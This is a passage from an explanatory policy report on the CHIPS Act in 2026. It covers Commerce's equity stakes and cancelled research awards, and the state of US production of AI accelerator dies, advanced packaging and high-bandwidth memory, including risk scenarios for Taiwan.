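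Intel was still building the Ohio fab in June 2026. Under the original award, the company could have lost money if it failed to finish the project. It no longer faces that penalty, so the fab's future depends mainly on whether Intel can find enough customers and cash.

### Shares in return for other awards

Commerce has since asked other companies for shares. GAO identified six that agreed to provide them under final awards made between August 2025 and July 2026:

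| Company | Federal support | Project |
|---|---|---|
| USA Rare Earth | $277 million grant, $1.3 billion loan | Rare-earth mining, metals and magnets |
| Crucible Metals | $210 million | Metal refinery |
| Vulcan Elements | $50 million | Magnet factory |
| SandboxAQ | $500 million | AI for developing chipmaking materials |
| I-Pulse | $250 million | Silicon-carbide chips for harsh environments |
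| xLight | $150 million | Light source for the most advanced chipmaking machines |

The first three awards came from the factory programme and the others from the research fund. Gelsinger, who ran Intel when it won its grant, is executive chairman of xLight, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Take $150 Million Stake in Chip Startup Led by Gelsinger* (2025). Another existing recipient, which GAO does not name, gave Commerce a warrant.

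Commerce plans to take shares in two more groups of companies. It has made nine preliminary awards for quantum computing, worth about $2 billion in total. On 29 July 2026 it also announced preliminary agreements worth $874 million with seven companies that supply parts of the computing industry. The administration as a whole has made about 30 deals for stakes in companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which argues that their legal basis is weak. A victory for Paisner could therefore affect other deals as well as Intel's.

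Commerce has not taken equity in every award recipient. GlobalFoundries said in August 2025 that the government had not taken a stake in it, and GAO reported no equity stakes in Bosch or Powerex, which won awards in the same period as USA Rare Earth.

Taking shares in return for the money also weakens the incentive to build in the United States. Suppose a factory would cost $10 billion in the United States and $9 billion abroad. A $1 billion grant closes the gap. If the government instead buys $1 billion of new shares at the market price, the company gets the same cash, but its existing owners give up $1 billion of the business, so the American factory is still the more expensive choice for them.

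USA Rare Earth's deal was close to this example, since Commerce received shares valued at $277 million for its $277 million grant. Such a deal can still help a company that struggles to raise money elsewhere, but it does little to offset higher American costs. Intel similarly warned investors in 2025 that its grants would no longer reduce its future operating costs if they were converted into shares.

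### The cancelled research awards

While taking stakes in companies, Commerce also cancelled $7.8 billion in research awards, out of the $11 billion that Congress had provided for research. Most of that was a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, a nonprofit set up to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center. The centre was meant to give companies and universities shared access to equipment that few could afford alone. Natcast had signed up 200 members and awarded $825 million for a research facility in New York to work on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the smallest patterns on chips.

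In August 2025 Commerce told Natcast that its award was void under the Government Corporation Control Act, which forbids an agency to create a corporation to act on its behalf unless Congress has specifically authorised it. The Justice Department concluded that Commerce had effectively created Natcast and that the CHIPS Act did not authorise this. Its lawyers had earlier advised that the arrangement was legal, but said they had since found errors in that reasoning. Natcast laid off its entire staff and closed in September.

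Commerce gave a different reason for ending a $285 million award to the Semiconductor Research Corporation, another nonprofit. The corporation was setting up an institute to build digital twins, which are computer models of factories that engineers can use to test changes before making them. Officials said the project did not match the administration's priorities.

GAO criticised Commerce for changing course without a detailed plan to meet the requirements Congress had set, and estimated that the change to the technology centre had wasted at least two years of planning and $64.1 million in administrative spending. It did not rule on whether Natcast was legal. Commerce has not publicly explained how its newer research awards, including those for quantum computing, fit the programmes Congress created.

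Commerce now plans to run the centre itself. It published a charter in April 2026, but by May it had not spoken to the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, all of which are supposed to take part. GAO recommended that Commerce produce a plan and timeline by August 2027, and the department agreed.

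## How much of the AI chip supply has moved to the United States

In late 2026 the United States makes some of the processors for AI accelerators. For example, TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator, introduced in 2024, in Arizona as well as in Taiwan. But the United States cannot build a complete accelerator from domestic parts. Factories in Asia supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and most of the advanced packaging takes place in Taiwan.

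A Blackwell accelerator contains two large dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. Each die is close to the largest area that a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, so Nvidia joins two to make a bigger processor. Eight stacks of HBM sit beside the dies and feed them data.

| Input | Main source in late 2026 | US capacity | CHIPS Act support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | Taiwan, with some from Arizona | TSMC's first Arizona fab makes N4 chips; 3-nanometre production due in the third quarter of 2027 | TSMC: $6.6 billion, plus up to $5 billion in loans |
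| HBM | South Korea, with some from Taiwan and Japan | None in volume; Micron's Idaho fab due to produce memory wafers by mid-2027, SK hynix's Indiana plant due in 2028 | Micron: $6.44 billion; SK hynix: $458 million, plus up to $500 million in loans |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Intel's plant in New Mexico; Amkor's Arizona plant due in 2028 | Amkor: $407 million; Intel: part of its main award |

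### Processors from Arizona

Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first American-made Blackwell wafer in October 2025. Outsiders can't tell how many have followed, because TSMC reports revenue by node and product type but not by fab. Apple and AMD also buy chips from TSMC's Arizona fab, so accelerators make up only part of its output.

The Arizona fab also can't yet make the newest designs. Nvidia designed Rubin, Blackwell's successor, for a 3-nanometre process, which TSMC won't have running in Arizona until 2027. TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2022, so Arizona will be almost five years behind. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman C.C. Wei said the company starts each new node in Taiwan because production has to work closely with research there.

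The same pattern is likely at 2 nanometres. TSMC began volume production in Taiwan in late 2025 and expects to more than double its yearly capacity in 2027, according to Wallstreetcn. TSMC's Arizona fabs should reach that node by the end of the decade. Until then, American fabs can add to the supply of accelerators, but Nvidia will depend on Taiwan for its best ones.

TSMC is still doing most of its expansion in Taiwan and plans only five or six new plants elsewhere over the next few years. Wei said in October 2026 that a team was also assessing sites in Texas, and that TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build. Neither effort had led to a commitment.

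### Packaging in Taiwan

Most AI accelerators use a TSMC packaging method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). TSMC mounts the processor dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a thin layer of very fine wiring, then attaches the assembly to a larger base that connects it to a circuit board. The short, dense connections in the thin layer carry data between the processor and memory much faster than the wiring on an ordinary board would.

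Reuters reported in December 2024 that TSMC was preparing to make Blackwell chips in Arizona but would have to send the wafers to Taiwan for packaging, because Arizona had no CoWoS capacity. That is probably still the usual route, because Amkor, an American packaging company, has not opened its Arizona plant, and TSMC's own packaging plants there are part of its long-term expansion plan.

Packaging has also limited production worldwide. Wei said in July 2026 that capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth", and he also mentioned a shortage of testing machines. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* that packaging, rather than wafer production, has at times limited how many accelerators Nvidia could ship.

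Accelerators are getting larger, which makes the problem harder. TSMC already produces packages with room for about five times the area of the largest single die, and it is developing versions with nine and 14 times that area. Larger packages take up more of a packaging line, so a plant can expand its floor space without finishing many more accelerators.

### Amkor and Intel

Amkor announced its plant in Peoria, Arizona, in November 2023. It later won $407 million in direct funding, according to NIST's *CHIPS For America Awards in Arizona*. In October 2025, the company expected production to begin in early 2028.

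Customers have since committed to more work than the first phase can handle. In September 2026 Amkor Technology announced a second phase that would expand the plant's cleanroom space from 33,000 to about 93,000 square metres and raise the total investment to about $12 billion. Amkor expects to start construction in late 2027 and finish by the end of 2029.

Two of the companies that most need packaging capacity have made agreements with Amkor. In June 2026, TSMC signed a ten-year deal (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026) to buy packaging and testing services from Amkor (Evertiq, *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US*, 2026). In July, Nvidia agreed to pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to expand in the United States. These deals make it much more likely that Arizona wafers will eventually be packaged in Arizona,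 but they add no capacity in 2026.

Intel, which already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, could also package AI chips in the United States. Its EMIB technology connects neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges in the base of the package. Wei said he would welcome Intel's newest version, EMIB-T, because customers could then buy more TSMC wafers and have another company package them. But an accelerator designed for CoWoS can't simply switch to EMIB, so Intel is more likely to package future chips than Blackwell.

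### The stalled packaging research

Commerce also has a research programme for advanced packaging. In January 2025 it awarded $100 million each to three organisations:

- Absolics, to develop package bases with a glass core
- Applied Materials, to develop bases with a silicon core
- Arizona State University, to develop a way of packaging many chips together on a wafer or a large panel

Commerce began reconsidering the awards in May 2025 to fit the new administration's priorities. According to GAO, Commerce paid one recipient about $11.3 million for milestones completed through April 2025. The recipient kept completing milestones until February 2026 but received no more money, and then stopped work. Commerce terminated another award in April 2026 before paying anything, and the remaining recipient had also received no money.

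By 15 July 2026 Commerce had paid less than 4% of the $300 million for packaging research and was still deciding whether to change or cancel the two surviving awards. GAO recommended that Commerce either go ahead with the awards or plan another way to meet the law's packaging requirements. The delay could leave American plants more dependent on foreign techniques in the 2030s. It did not cause the 2026 packaging shortage, because this kind of research takes years to reach a factory.

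### HBM and the memory shortage

Each HBM stack has a base die at the bottom that manages the flow of data between the memory and the processor. Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large volumes. SK hynix and Samsung make theirs mainly in South Korea, and Micron, although American, has relied on its factories in Taiwan and Japan.

SK hynix plans to package high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in West Lafayette, Indiana, from the second half of 2028. Federal support for the plant consists of up to $458 million in direct funding and up to $500 million in loans. The plant will stack and package memory dies but won't make them, so it will still need DRAM wafers from South Korea.

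Micron could eventually both make DRAM and package it into HBM in the United States. Its Idaho fabs will make the DRAM, and in June 2025 the company said it would also bring HBM packaging to the country. If it builds the fab before the packaging facilities, American DRAM will have to travel to Asia and back for packaging before it reaches an American accelerator, as processors made in Arizona do now.

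Some HBM also depends on TSMC. Wei listed HBM base dies among the products that use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which will run only in Taiwan until the company's fabs in Arizona and Japan begin using it. An HBM stack from South Korea can therefore contain a base die made in Taiwan.

AI companies' demand for HBM has contributed to a wider memory shortage. Micron said in 2024 that HBM3E, the generation in Blackwell, takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DDR5 memory for the same amount of storage. A manufacturer that switches wafers to HBM therefore loses much more ordinary memory than it gains in HBM. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of available memory capacity, Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

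The shortage has been very profitable for memory makers. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, well above TSMC's own. Nvidia has responded to the shortage by securing supplies of HBM4, the next generation, from SK hynix. Long-term contracts protect the largest buyers but don't increase the supply of memory, so smaller accelerator companies may find less left to buy.

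### From wafers to accelerators

A simple estimate shows how much an American fab could contribute. Suppose TSMC used 10,000 wafers a month in Arizona only for accelerators like Blackwell. That is a hypothetical number, half the 20,000 wafers a month that TSMC planned for its first Arizona fab in 2020. The other assumptions are:

- A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 63 dies of 814 square millimetres, the size of the processor in Nvidia's older H100.
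- 70% of the dies work.
- Each accelerator needs two working dies, and none fail during packaging.

Each wafer then yields about 44 good dies, enough for 22 accelerators. At 10,000 wafers a month, that is about 2.6 million accelerators a year. The total would be about 1.9 million if half the dies worked and 3 million if 80% did.

For comparison, Nvidia forecast in October 2025 that it would ship 20 million Blackwell and Rubin processors by the end of 2026, counting each die separately. That is 10 million two-die accelerators over roughly two years, or about 5 million a year. A single fab could therefore supply a large share of Nvidia's processors if TSMC gave it enough of the work. The 2.6 million figure is not an estimate of Arizona's current output.

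The number of finished accelerators also can't exceed what the packaging plants can handle or what the HBM supply allows. At eight stacks each, 2.6 million accelerators need about 21 million stacks of HBM. The limits below are invented to show the effect:

| Case | Packaging limit | HBM available | Finished accelerators a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of both | None | More than 21 million stacks | 2.6 million |
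| Scarce packaging | 1.2 million accelerators | More than 21 million stacks | 1.2 million |
| Scarce packaging and memory | 1.2 million accelerators | 8 million stacks | 1 million |
| No HBM | Any | None | 0 |

The last case is a hypothetical late 2026 in which American companies can use only American HBM. More wafers from Arizona would not change the result.

### If Taiwan's supply stopped

Supporters of the CHIPS Act see domestic fabs as insurance against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan or a severe earthquake there. Sceptics answer that the fabs offer little protection while another essential part comes from abroad. Which side is right depends on the type and timing of the disruption.

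An earthquake would be easier to handle. One in January 2025 cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion, partly because it ruined wafers in production. If a stronger one closed a fab in Taiwan but left the packaging plants and ports working, TSMC's Arizona fab could already keep sending wafers to those plants, although it couldn't replace chips made on nodes newer than its own.

A blockade would cut Arizona off from the packaging plants. It could also stop Taiwan's fabs without damaging them, because the island imports nearly all its fuel. During a disruption in the Middle East in April 2026, TSMC told investors that Taiwan's government had secured enough liquefied natural gas through at least May. The company also keeps reserves of helium, hydrogen and other supplies, but those are of little use without electricity.

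In a blockade, the accelerators already in American data centres would keep running, and the immediate loss would be new ones and replacements for any that failed. If US computing power was on course to double within a year and all new supply stopped, the country would end the year with about half the computing power it had expected, despite losing almost none of what it already had. A short blockade would therefore harm AI development much less than a long one.

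The Arizona fab would help with the recovery because it could keep making processor dies as long as its materials lasted, and companies could store the dies until packaging became available. At the rate estimated above, six months of production would provide enough dies for 1.3 million accelerators.

US protection against losing Taiwanese supply should improve considerably after 2028 if Amkor's Arizona packaging plant opens on time. Companies could then make and package processors in Arizona without sending them to Taiwan, but they would still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes mainly from South Korea. A war over Taiwan might also disrupt shipping from South Korea. Makers of package substrates also depend on an insulating film that comes mostly from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto.

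Shortages of less advanced chips could also cause problems. Servers cannot run accelerators without power-management chips, which foundries make on much older nodes. Wei said in July that AI data centres need large numbers of these chips and that they were already in short supply.

### Would AI demand have been enough?

Sceptics also argue that the AI boom would have brought these factories to the United States without subsidies. Amkor's expansion supports this argument, because Nvidia's advance payment alone is more than three and a half times Amkor's federal grant, and Amkor attributes its second phase to customers' commitments.

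The original plant is harder to explain by AI demand, because Amkor announced it after Congress had passed the CHIPS Act and well before Nvidia made its payment. Packaging companies had built most of their capacity in Asia, where costs are lower and the fabs are nearby. The grant may have helped start a project that AI demand then made much larger.

Commerce put relatively little money into the parts of the supply chain that now look weakest. Amkor and SK hynix together won about $865 million in direct funding, less than 3% of the $31.7 billion that Commerce had awarded by July 2026. Packaging plants cost less than fabs, and Micron's much larger award may eventually lead to HBM production in the United States. But TSMC puts 10% to 20% of its investment into packaging, testing and related work, which suggests Commerce could have spent more on packaging without neglecting fabs.
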